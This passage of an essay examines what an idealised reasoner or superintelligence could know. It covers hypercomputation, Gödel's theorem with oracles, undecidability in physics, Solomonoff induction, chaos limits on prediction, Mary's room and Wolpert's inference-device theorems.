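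Accelerating machines can reach higher levels of this hierarchy if they run inside one another. To settle the question about pairs of primes, an outer machine would check each *n* in turn, and during each of its ever-shorter steps an inner machine would search all the numbers beyond that *n* for a pair. Each further layer of machines reaches one more level. But no machine in the hierarchy can answer every question about machines with the same powers as itself, so even this form of premise 1 doesn't make premise 2 true.

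### Gödel's theorem with an oracle

Gödel's first theorem applies only when a program can list the axioms. A reasoner with a halting oracle could add every true Π₁ sentence to Peano arithmetic as an axiom, which no ordinary program can do. The new system is sound, settles Goldbach's conjecture and proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it still cannot prove Goodstein's theorem.

Consistency no longer guarantees incompleteness for systems whose axioms only an oracle can list. The reasoner could go through all the statements of arithmetic and accept each one unless Peano arithmetic, together with the statements already accepted, refutes it. The oracle can determine whether a refutation exists, because one exists exactly when a search for it stops. The resulting system is consistent and complete but contains falsehoods. For example, one can write a program M that searches Peano arithmetic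 for a proof that M never stops. M never stops, but Peano arithmetic cannot refute "M stops", so the reasoner accepts that statement if it comes first on the list.

The incompleteness argument here has to assume soundness instead of consistency. If an oracle program could list axioms that were sound and complete for arithmetic, an oracle program could decide every arithmetical statement by listing proofs until it found one for the statement or its negation. It could then decide whether any given oracle program stops, which no oracle program can do. So a sound system of this kind is always incomplete.

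In *Hypercomputation*, a survey of machines that would compute more than Turing machines, Ord argues that the negative results of Gödel, Turing and Chaitin all depend on the nature of physics, and that this weakens them. Physics does determine which systems and questions real machines can handle, but the theorems themselves don't depend on it. If a machine could compute more than a Turing machine, the sound systems it made usable would still have the same kind of limits, at a higher level.

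Ord also argues that the failure to build such machines should not be taken as evidence that they are impossible. He compares the subject to non-Euclidean geometry, which many people dismissed as fanciful until Einstein used it to describe the universe. The comparison is a fair warning against dogmatism, but non-Euclidean geometry became physics because astronomers could test its predictions. The proposals for stronger machines have so far run into specific physical obstacles.

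### Two different Church–Turing theses

The Church–Turing thesis is about procedures that a person could follow by rote, and the evidence for it is strong. In the 1930s Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing defined computation in three quite different ways, and all three definitions cover the same functions.

People often confuse the Church–Turing thesis with a claim about nature. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) separates the original thesis from a physical one, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any computer can. It also describes David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any physical system perfectly, giving the same results with the same probabilities. A working black-hole computer that computed more than a Turing machine would refute the physical thesis but not the original one, which covers only what a person can compute by following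 written rules.

Deutsch's mention of probabilities matters because nature may produce uncomputable results that don't help anyone solve problems. If the clicks of a Geiger counter are truly random, an endless record of them in 0s and 1s would almost certainly be a string that no program prints. But in 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved, in effect, that a machine with a source of fair coin tosses cannot reliably compute any function that ordinary programs can't. An ordinary program can work through every possible sequence of tosses and see which answer comes up most often.

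Nature might also contain an uncomputable number. Ord describes one, called Turing's constant, whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program on a list stops and 0 if it doesn't. If the ratio of two particles' masses equaled this number, physicists could find out whether programs on the list stop by measuring it. But each additional binary digit would require twice the precision. In 2021 physicists measured ratios between the frequencies of atomic clocks to 18 decimal digits, or only about 60 binary digits, in one of the most precise measurements ever made.

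Recognising such a number, or any other natural oracle, would be difficult too. Physicists could confirm the oracle's "stops" answers by running the programs, but they could not prove some of its "never stops" answers in any system they accepted. For those, they would have to rely on its record and on a physical theory of how it worked. The reasoner's knowledge that certain programs never stop would then be like people's knowledge that the Sun will rise tomorrow, and premise 2 would depend on observation even in mathematics.

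### Quantum computers

Quantum computers exist, and for some problems the known quantum methods are much faster than any known method for ordinary computers. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast quantum method for factoring large numbers, and nobody knows a fast method for ordinary computers. But an ordinary computer can eventually factor any number by trying every possible divisor, so Shor's method saves time without computing anything an ordinary computer couldn't.

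The same is true of everything a quantum computer does. Its basic unit, the qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Two qubits can be in a combination of 00, 01, 10 and 11, which takes four numbers to describe, and *n* qubits take 2^*n* numbers. Each step of a quantum computation changes these numbers by ordinary arithmetic. An ordinary computer can therefore store the numbers, update them as accurately as necessary, and work out the probability of each result. For 300 qubits it would have to store about 2 × 10^90 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a reasoner with unlimited memory could do so.

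A qubit has infinitely many possible states, but measuring it gives a single 0 or 1, and the rest of the description is lost. This counts against the idea, held by some people, that a qubit could store infinitely much information and so take computers beyond Turing's limits.

Quantum computers could still be useful for building a superintelligence. A machine can be far better than humans at cognitive work without computing anything uncomputable, and faster hardware might help engineers build such a machine. Only a reasoner that already had unlimited time would gain nothing from quantum hardware.

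The physicist Tien Kieu claimed in the early 2000s that a quantum device could decide whether any polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Such a device would solve the halting problem, by Matiyasevich's theorem. Kieu proposed a system with one state for each possible choice of numbers, where the state's energy is the square of the difference between the equation's two sides. The equation then has a solution exactly when the lowest energy is zero. For *x*² + *y*² = 5, the state for *x* = 1 and *y* = 2 has energy zero, while for *x*² + *y*² = 3, no state has an energy below 1.

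To find the lowest state, Kieu would start with a simpler system in its own lowest state and gradually change it into the one he wanted. If the change is slow enough, quantum theory predicts that the system will very probably end in the lowest state. How slow the change must be depends on the equation, and no program can calculate a safe speed for every equation. Kieu proposed a test to recognise when the device had succeeded. In 2006 Warren Smith published small counterexamples to a crucial step in the argument and explained why he saw no way to repair it.

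### Undecidable questions in physics

Physicists have nevertheless found undecidable problems in their models. In *Undecidability in Physics*, Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues (2024) date most of the first results to the 1980s and early 1990s, and attribute a recent revival of interest mainly to quantum information theory.

The best-known undecidability result in physics concerns the spectral gap, the difference between the lowest energy a material can have and the next lowest. Whether there is a gap largely determines how the material behaves near absolute zero. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no program can decide, for every possible set of forces between neighbouring particles in a square grid, whether the grid has a gap as it becomes infinitely large. For each number *n*, the paper constructs forces that produce a gap if a certain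 Turing machine stops on input *n*, and no gap if it runs forever.

The construction combines three ideas:

1. The grid's lowest-energy state contains a record of the Turing machine's whole run, with all the steps in superposition. The forces add a little energy if the record includes the machine stopping.
2. One record would make no difference to an enormous grid. So the forces also arrange the particles' states in a tiling that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes. Each square has its own copy of the machine along one edge. If the machine stops, every large enough square adds energy, and the total grows with the grid.
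3. The grid also includes a second system, which has no gap by itself. If the machine stops, the added energy pushes this system's levels out of the way and leaves a gap. If the machine runs forever, they stay where they are.

No real material is infinitely large. For any finite grid, an unlimited reasoner could calculate the energies and find the gap, just as anyone can find out whether a program stops within a billion steps. The problem is undecidable only in the limit of infinite size. In some of these models, the grid appears to have no gap until it reaches a certain size, when a large gap opens, and no program can calculate that size in general. A laboratory that tested larger and larger samples without finding a gap could not, in general, tell whether one would open at a larger size.

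Cubitt and colleagues describe their models as "highly artificial". Each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and nobody knew whether the result would still hold if the forces changed slightly. The 2015 proof also required at least two dimensions, a restriction that *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) removed. None of these models provides a machine that solves the halting problem. The models do show that physicists can describe the forces in a system exactly and still have no general method for predicting its behaviour in the limit.

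### The claim that the universe cannot be a simulation

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, draw a much stronger conclusion from undecidability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory of everything that is wholly algorithmic would be a formal system with a finite or listable set of axioms. It would be consistent and include arithmetic.
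2. By Gödel's theorem, some truths in its language have no proof in it.
3. These truths correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. So a complete account of reality needs something non-algorithmic, which they represent by adding a "truth predicate" that certifies truths no program can list.
5. A simulation is algorithmic, so it would leave this part of reality out. The universe therefore cannot be a simulation.

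The claim reached the public as an established result. Castanet's *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* reported that the researchers had "mathematically proven" that a simulated universe is impossible.

Barrow had already examined an older version of the first two steps. The physicist and priest Stanley Jaki used Gödel's theorem to argue that no theory could prove that the world must be as it is, while Freeman Dyson welcomed the theorem as a sign that science would never end. Barrow sees no reason for incompleteness to prevent physicists from finding the laws of nature, though he expects it to limit what they can predict from those laws. He also points out that the theorem applies only to systems that include full arithmetic.

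Even if a theory of everything includes arithmetic, step 3 is unsupported. Faizal and colleagues define the relevant truths as statements that hold of the natural numbers, then assert that the unprovable ones correspond to facts about black holes. A commenter quoted in Denkenberger's forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) objects that the paper never explains why undecidable statements must have counterparts in our universe. Faizal and colleagues also misstate Chaitin's theorem when they claim that a theory cannot decide any statement above a certain complexity. Robinson arithmetic, for example, proves *s* = *s* for numbers of any complexity.

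The most serious problem is in step 5. Redden (2025) objects in *Provability vs. Execution* that a limit on what a theory can prove is not a limit on what a computer can run. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, which uses a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Turing machines can be built out of these cells, so no program can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it eventually settles down. If step 5 were valid, it would follow that nobody could simulate the game, yet any laptop can work out the next generation because the rules never require it to settle an undecidable question first.

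Redden is less convincing when he cites the Church–Turing thesis to explain why nobody has shown that stronger machines are physically possible. The original thesis doesn't concern physical machines in general, and the physical thesis is the claim in dispute. But his main objection doesn't depend on this explanation.

Two published letters defended the argument without answering that objection. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, praised the argument and suggested locating the non-algorithmic understanding in nature instead of in human minds. Khan had written earlier papers with Faizal, so this was not an independent assessment. In a letter with the same title, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) agreed and described their position as extending the argument of Lucas and Penrose "from mind to world". They wrote that human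 reasoning might be inconsistent but that reality cannot be.

This change weakens the argument. Consistency and completeness are properties of sets of statements, and nature doesn't derive statements from axioms. In the Game of Life, some patterns never settle down even though a given formal system cannot prove it. No truth predicate is needed to make this happen, since each cell just follows the rule. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2026) accepts the point about incompleteness but rejects the conclusions Faizal and colleagues draw from it.

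A sound argument of this kind would have to start from physics. *Can we debug the Universe?* (2009) argues that if some natural process does what no Turing machine can, we should not expect any program to simulate the whole universe. This is reasonable, but nobody has found such a process. The failure of the 2025 argument doesn't show that the universe is a simulation, or even that its laws are computable.

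Suppose the laws of physics are computable, and physicists find a program that reproduces the universe exactly. Given the universe's starting conditions, an unlimited reasoner could run the program to find out what happens at any given time. But if the universe lets computers run and expand their memory without end, the reasoner still couldn't decide every question about whether something *ever* happens, because some of those questions would be about whether a program stops.

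## Knowledge that needs observation as well as computation

To run the universe as a program, a reasoner needs the right program and the right starting conditions. It could list every possible program and starting condition, but it couldn't tell from the list which ones are real. The blog post *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* divides what Laplace's imagined intelligence needed into laws, data and computation. Unlimited computing power supplies only the computation, and premise 3 assumes the reasoner already has the laws and data.

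Suppose a reasoner observes the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and wants to know the next one. If the numbers double each time, it is 32. But they could also be the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into by marking points on its edge and joining every pair with a straight line. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31. Both rules fit all five numbers, so no calculation on those numbers can show which rule produced them. Observing the sixth number would rule out at least one of the rules.

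Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, makes this exact. For two hypotheses A and B:

P(A given the data) / P(B given the data) = P(A) / P(B) × P(data given A) / P(data given B)

If A and B make the data equally probable, the last fraction is 1, and the data leave the odds between them unchanged. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. The watch may be right, but it may also be three o'clock with the watch two hours slow, or ten o'clock with the watch three hours fast because a friend altered it as a joke. All three hypotheses predict the same reading. We believe the first because we have learned from other observations that most watches keep time and few friends play this joke.

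Scientists face the same problem. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unknown planet, which astronomers named Vulcan, but that planet doesn't exist. The irregularity was also compatible with a different law of gravity, which Einstein found in 1915.

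More data can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict all the same observations. In Newton's physics, everything would look the same whether the whole universe were at rest or drifting steadily in one direction. Gottfried Leibniz argued that there is no difference between the two cases to know about. If he was wrong, no reasoner could discover by observation which one is true.

### An ideal learner

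In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of learning, Solomonoff induction, that considers every explanation a program can express. It discards the programs whose output conflicts with the data so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^−*L*, where *L* is its length in bits (*Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, 2025). To predict the next symbol, the learner adds up the weights of the programs that print each possible continuation.

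Suppose the shortest program for the doubling rule takes 40 bits and the shortest for the circle rule takes 60. After 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the doubling program has 2^20 times the weight, so between these two the learner favours 32 over 31 by about a million to one. If the next number is 31, that rules out the doubling program. The learner had already considered the circle rule, but it needed to see the sixth number before it could prefer that rule.

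If a program of *K* bits produces an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and the learner always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it, the learner makes at most *K* mistakes. In a suitable programming language, the weights initially add up to no more than 1. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong symbol had at least as much weight as those that predicted the right one. The program that produces the sequence is never removed, so the total never falls below that program's weight, 2^−*K*, and can halve at most *K* times. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 mistakes per bit from a theorem that also covers random sequences.

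If a program can compute the true probabilities for a random sequence, the learner's probabilities approach them. Let *K* now be the length of the shortest such program in bits. The sum of the expected squared prediction errors over the whole endless sequence is at most *K* ln 2, or about 0.69*K*, plus a constant. For a program of 1,000 bits, this is about 693 plus the constant. Because the sum is finite, the expected squared errors must shrink towards zero.

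The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. A short program can print a trillion 0s followed by endless 1s. After seeing the trillion 0s, the learner would confidently predict another 0 and be wrong. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that the method succeeds once the data are sufficiently longer than the program that generates them, so even an ideal learner has to wait for enough data.

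No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because the learner can't always tell whether a program still running will print the rest of the data. An unlimited reasoner could compute the weights only in the limit, by repeatedly revising its estimates.

No other program could replace the method either. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof based on an argument by Hilary Putnam. Given any program that always outputs a probability for the next symbol, we can write a second program that runs it, as in the halting proof, and keeps choosing a symbol to which the first gives at most 50 per cent. The resulting sequence follows a definite rule that the first program never learns. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) reports Solomonoff's related result that any predictor satisfying his error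 bound must be uncomputable.

The weights also depend on the programming language. For any string, however complicated, we could design a language in which a one-bit program prints it. Two unlimited reasoners that used different languages could therefore disagree about what follows 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 without either miscalculating. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recommends using a "natural" language without such biases, but concedes that nobody has defined this rigorously. Sterkenburg questions whether the preference for short programs matters much, since the learner's eventual success depends on giving every program some weight. On any sequence that a program can produce, the two reasoners' predictions would converge given enough data.

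### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is about how much a reasoner could learn from very little data. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a code that delivers one bit per second. The first message has 4,194,304 bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive. Scientists work out that the message is a picture of a world with five dimensions of space, and they use further pictures, sent ten years apart, to infer its physics. The senders, who are slow and not very bright, never realise how much they have revealed.

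Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". It would be considering the theory directly, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. Yudkowsky accepts that data can reveal only so much, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But this limit is high. Twenty bits could pick out one of a million equally likely hypotheses, and three uncompressed frames of 640 × 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits.

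titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, answered in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The reply grants that the first few frames would be very informative. A reasoner might infer from them that objects exist in three dimensions and that falling things accelerate. But later frames mostly repeat what earlier ones showed, and many of the bits are irrelevant. A camera with its lens cap on can produce millions of pixels and reveal almost nothing.

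The frames would also contain little evidence for Newton's law of gravity, which says that all masses attract one another. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the reasoner would have to suppose that an enormous mass, the Earth, lies mostly out of view. titotal lists simpler explanations, such as that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

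The spaceship is an especially good example because Einstein built general relativity on the principle that, within a small enough region, gravity and acceleration have the same effects. If general relativity is true, nobody could tell gravity from acceleration using a short video of one apple. Physicists needed far more precise observations to distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, about a hundredth of a degree, and the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. titotal also reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and of grass were computer graphics, made with code that included neither theory of gravity.

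The two sides partly disagree about what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes him to mean that the reasoner would give general relativity a fairly high probability, and the objections to this are convincing. But a reasoner could *consider* the theory with much less evidence. Solomonoff's learner considers it before seeing any frames, because it considers every theory that a program can express. Defenders of Yudkowsky add that the theory's equations are short for anyone who already knows the geometry, so it might start with a fairly high probability. But three frames that fit general relativity and Newtonian gravity equally well couldn't change their relative probabilities. Yudkowsky's broader point, that a better reasoner could learn much more than people do from the same evidence, doesn't depend on the apple example.

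### Starting with a library

A superintelligence would probably have more to work with than three frames. If it could read, it could look up general relativity in an encyclopedia, along with the measurements that support it. Centuries of experiments are available as text, and titotal agrees that no real system would be as short of data as the one in the example. An unlimited reasoner could also find connections that human readers had missed. In 1986, Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked fish oil to changes in the blood, while others linked the opposite changes to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing any experiments, but doctors still had to test it.

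Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that knowledge is often a tighter limit than computing power. A student who has learned everything in 20 physics textbooks wouldn't reach a superhuman understanding by reading 180 more, because those would mostly repeat the first 20. Other knowledge is in private records or people's heads, or doesn't exist yet and has to be found by experiment. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials to find a good filament for his light bulb.

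Unlimited computing power could replace part of a search like Edison's. Physicists already know the quantum equations that govern ordinary materials, but solving them exactly is impractical on real computers. An unlimited reasoner could solve them and work out how pure carbon or tungsten behaves when hot. But it would still have to measure a particular piece of wire to find its impurities.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

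In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An initial error of ε becomes about ε*e*^(λ*t*) after time *t*, where λ measures how fast errors grow. The forecast fails when the error reaches the largest value we can tolerate, δ. Apart from a constant, this gives the formula in Ganguly (2025), *Dual Computational Horizons*, for how far ahead a prediction can reach:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

Measuring a million times more precisely divides ε by a million, which adds ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ, to *T*. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, so each millionfold improvement adds only about 20 days.

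*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tested this on a simple rule that squares the last number and subtracts 1.9 each second. Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, then 0.8225, and keeps jumping between −2 and 2. With a starting error of one part in ten billion, the forecast lasted 49 seconds. Making that error a million times smaller extended the forecast to 74 seconds. If the number were a position in metres, even measuring it to the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres, would only about triple the original 49-second forecast.

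More computing power doesn't help here, because the error is in the input. If the reasoner knew the starting number was exactly 0.5, it could calculate every later number exactly. But no instrument can measure a position to infinitely many decimal places.

Weather may be even less predictable than the formula suggests. Heninger and Johnson report that after about 10 days, detailed simulations are less accurate than the historical averages for the same place. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however much data forecasters collect. Errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so measuring ever smaller swirls extends the forecast by less and less.

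Heninger and Johnson conclude that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that some uncertainty remains at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until it affects things we can see. They grant that a reasoner may still be able to predict averages, as climate scientists do, although in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably. They suspect that chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they describe this question as partly unsolved.

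Heninger and Johnson's conclusion is sound, but it leaves ample room for machines to exceed human ability. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* goes further and argues that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people. That argument treats intelligence as the ability to see further into the future, but a reasoner that found a cure for malaria would be very useful even if its weather forecasts were no better than ours. The paper itself points out that predicting share prices five seconds further ahead could be enough to dominate trading.

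Critics reply that good plans avoid relying on unpredictable things. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, rather than calculating where it will be after twenty bounces. People can build a roof without being able to predict rain a month ahead. In the Understanding AI article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point about molecular machines. A smarter designer could choose a structure that works despite uncertainty, as Lego bricks click into place without careful measurement. The article still predicts that such inventions will need years of trial and error, and neither it nor Bostrom can yet point to a working example.

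Chaos can even help a planner, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity near the Earth and Moon to send a spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel. The controllers had to keep measuring its position and correcting its course. So the reasoner can often achieve a result without being able to predict everything on the way.

### Chance, lost records and distant galaxies

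There may be no evidence of some events before they happen. A nucleus of technetium-99m, which hospitals use in scans, has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within about six hours. On the usual interpretation of quantum theory, nothing in the present determines when it will decay. In David Bohm's rival theory, the hidden positions of particles do determine the time, but nobody can measure them well enough to predict it. On either theory, the reasoner has to observe the nucleus to find out when it decays.

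The evidence for other facts no longer exists in usable form. Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, and only seven survive complete. Printing every possible text would not recover the rest, because the reasoner couldn't tell which ones Sophocles wrote. The laws of physics may preserve every detail of the past in scattered form, but some of the light that carried those details left the Earth long ago, and nobody can catch up with it.

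Distance also limits what can be observed. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light leaving a galaxy today will probably never reach us if the galaxy is now more than about 17 billion light-years away. The reasoner could estimate how many stars explode in such a galaxy in an average century, but could never learn whether a particular one explodes today.

### Skill

The missing knowledge discussed so far consists of facts, but people also know how to do things. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that this differs from knowing that something is true. To turn a bicycle right, a rider first steers slightly left, which makes the bicycle lean right. Most cyclists do this without being able to describe it, and someone who has read the description can still fall off. If Ryle is right, a reasoner could know every truth about cycling without knowing how to ride.

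Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowledge of a fact. On their view, the rider knows that a particular way of moving is a way to ride, and knows this in a practical form that guides action. Someone who has only read about cycling, they say, doesn't yet know the fact in this form.

On either view, computation can produce skill. A program can control a bicycle by repeatedly measuring its lean and adjusting the handlebars. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, became better at the game than any person by playing against itself. Unlike a chess program, a cycling program needs measurements from observation, such as the bicycle's weight and the grip of its tyres.

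### What Mary learns

Experience is a harder case. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour and the brain. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

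If Frank Jackson was right, a reasoner could have all the physical data and unlimited computing power and still not know every truth. His argument is appealing because Mary's surprise at seeing color for the first time seems natural. She might think, "So *this* is what other people have been experiencing," which sounds like a discovery about them as well as herself.

Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would be surprised. He thought that we imagine someone who knows a great deal about colour, not someone who knows everything physical about it. In his version, people try to trick Mary with a blue banana, and she notices at once because she knows exactly how her brain should react to yellow and to blue. His example gives us reason to be careful about trusting our imagination, but Mary could recognise the colour by its effects on her even if she had been unable to imagine it beforehand.

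Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis thought that Mary gains abilities, such as recognising red at a glance, remembering it and imagining it, but learns no new fact. Critics point out that she can now wonder whether tomatoes look the same to her neighbour, which seems to be a question about facts. Other philosophers say that she learns an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and later learns that Samuel Clemens did. Their critics say that her new way of thinking about red must itself involve some fact that she didn't know. Jackson eventually rejected his own argument, though other philosophers still defend it.

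If Mary gains only an ability or a new way of thinking about an old fact, she was not missing any truth. If she learns a new fact, premise 3 has to include experiences among the reasoner's inputs. She might not need to look at a red object to have the experience, because she could use her knowledge of the brain to stimulate her own visual system until she saw red. But she would then have produced the experience instead of deriving what it is like.

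## Limits on a reasoner that is part of the world it studies

Suppose a reasoner has unlimited computing power, the correct laws of physics and as many measurements as it wants. We ask it, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If it answers "yes", its answer is not "no", so it is wrong. If it answers "no", the correct answer was "yes", so it is also wrong. Its computing power can't help, because neither of the two possible answers is correct.

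The reasoner can still stay silent. It may also know what it is about to say. If it always says "yes" when it has no correct answer, it can work out that it will say "yes" here, and that the truth is therefore "no". It can't express this by answering the question, but an observer could give the correct answer.

The physicist Donald MacKay claimed, more broadly, that a prediction about someone's future can't account for how learning it will affect them. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, replies that control theory, which engineers use to steer machines, refutes this. Suppose a navigation app announces that crossing a bridge will take 20 minutes, and so many drivers choose the bridge that it takes 40. If the app announces 40 minutes, most drivers stay away and it takes 20. If traffic responds gradually, some announcement in between, perhaps 30 minutes, will come true, but a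 yes-or-no prediction has no intermediate value to announce.

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes a laboratory version of the problem. For any predictor that always finishes within a stated time, the paper constructs an experiment that runs the predictor on a description of the experiment, then does the opposite of the first thing predicted, as the program D does in the halting proof.

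### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, turned the puzzle about "no" into a theorem that covers observation and memory as well as prediction. His framework has four parts:

- U is the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Each history covers the whole of time.
- A device has a setup, X, and a conclusion, Y. The setup includes the question the device has to answer and any data or program it receives. The conclusion is "yes" or "no", and each of these occurs in at least one history.
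- A fact, Γ, is anything that differs between histories, such as next Tuesday's weather in Lisbon.
- The device infers Γ if, for every possible value of Γ, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does Γ have this value?" In every history with that setup, the device must answer "yes" exactly when Γ has the value.

The table shows a device that infers whether it will rain, in a universe with only four possible histories.

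| Question in the setup | Weather | Device's answer | Correct answer to "Is the device's answer 'no'?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain? | Rain | Yes | No |
| Will it rain? | Dry | No | Yes |
| Will it be dry? | Rain | No | Yes |
| Will it be dry? | Dry | Yes | No |

The device is always right about the weather, but the last two columns differ in every row. This gives a proof that every device fails to infer some fact:

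1. Take any device, and let Γ be the device's own answer. Γ is a fact in Wolpert's sense because both answers occur.
2. To infer Γ, the device needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is the answer 'no'?"
3. In every history with this setup, the device would have to answer "yes" exactly when it answers "no". This can't happen in any history, so there is no such setup.

The proof doesn't rely on chaos, quantum uncertainty or the speed of light, and it applies even to a device that contains an oracle for the halting problem. The order of events doesn't matter either. Even if someone put the correct answer into the device's program, the device would still output the wrong one.

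The device can be wrong even about a question that doesn't mention it. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and never lead from two different states to the same later state. Let H be the set of states the universe could be in at midnight if the device's display shows "yes" at noon. "Will the universe be outside H at midnight?" is a question about the positions of particles, but its answer is "yes" exactly when the device shows "no" at noon, so the device always gets it wrong. Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, Laplace was mistaken about prediction even in a deterministic universe, if his imagined intelligence is part of that universe.

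Wolpert's definition of inference is very easy to satisfy. Suppose that asking a device "Is the door open?" makes it shut the door and answer "no", while asking "Is the door shut?" makes it open the door and answer "no". Both answers are correct, so the device infers the state of the door under this definition, although most people would say it had cheated. Such a permissive definition makes the impossibility result stronger, because even devices like this can't infer everything.

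Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* reports that some quantities are beyond every device in the universe. That overstates Wolpert's theorem, which shows that each device fails to infer some fact, but the fact may differ between devices. Wolpert also proves that for any fact, we can define a device that infers it, though building that device may be impossible.

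### Two devices that predict each other

If every device misses something, a second device might fill the gap. Wolpert's next theorem limits how far this can work in both directions. Suppose Alice and Bob can choose their setups independently, so that any setup of hers can occur together with any setup of his. Then they can't both infer each other's answers:

1. If Alice infers Bob's answer, she has a setup for "Is Bob's answer 'yes'?" With this setup, her answer always matches his.
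2. If Bob infers Alice's answer, he has a setup for "Is Alice's answer 'no'?" With this setup, his answer is always the opposite of hers.
3. Because their setups are independent, both can occur in the same history. In that history their answers would have to be the same and also different, which is impossible.

Three people can predict one another's answers in a circle, though. Suppose Alice predicts Bob's answer, Bob predicts Carol's and Carol predicts Alice's, and each asks either "Is it 'yes'?" or "Is it 'no'?" They can all be right as long as an even number of them ask "Is it 'no'?" Any two of them can choose their questions freely, but those choices determine the third person's question.

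Wolpert also considers devices that can control one another. One device *strongly infers* another if it can force the other into any setup and also predict the resulting answer. No two devices can do this to each other, even if their setups aren't independent. Suppose Bob has a setup in which his answer is always the opposite of Alice's. To strongly infer Bob, Alice would need a setup that forced him into that one and made her answer always match his, which is a contradiction. So at most one device in a universe can strongly infer all the others, which is why Wolpert jokingly calls his results a "monotheism theorem", according to *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge* (Marshall, 2018).

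Two devices that are only sometimes right about each other face a related limit. In the simplest case, each device has two equally likely setups, independent of the other's. If accuracy runs from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right about the other device's answer), the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. For example, both devices can reach 1/2 if each is always right about one question and guesses the answer to the other question.

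### How much a device has to miss

Aaronson told Scientific American that this sort of limit "always seemed pretty obvious to me", and he doubted that Laplace would have disagreed, though he thought it was often useful to spell out the assumptions behind an idea. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert calls some of the proofs about Laplace's intelligence "almost trivial" and says that their interest lies in what they imply.

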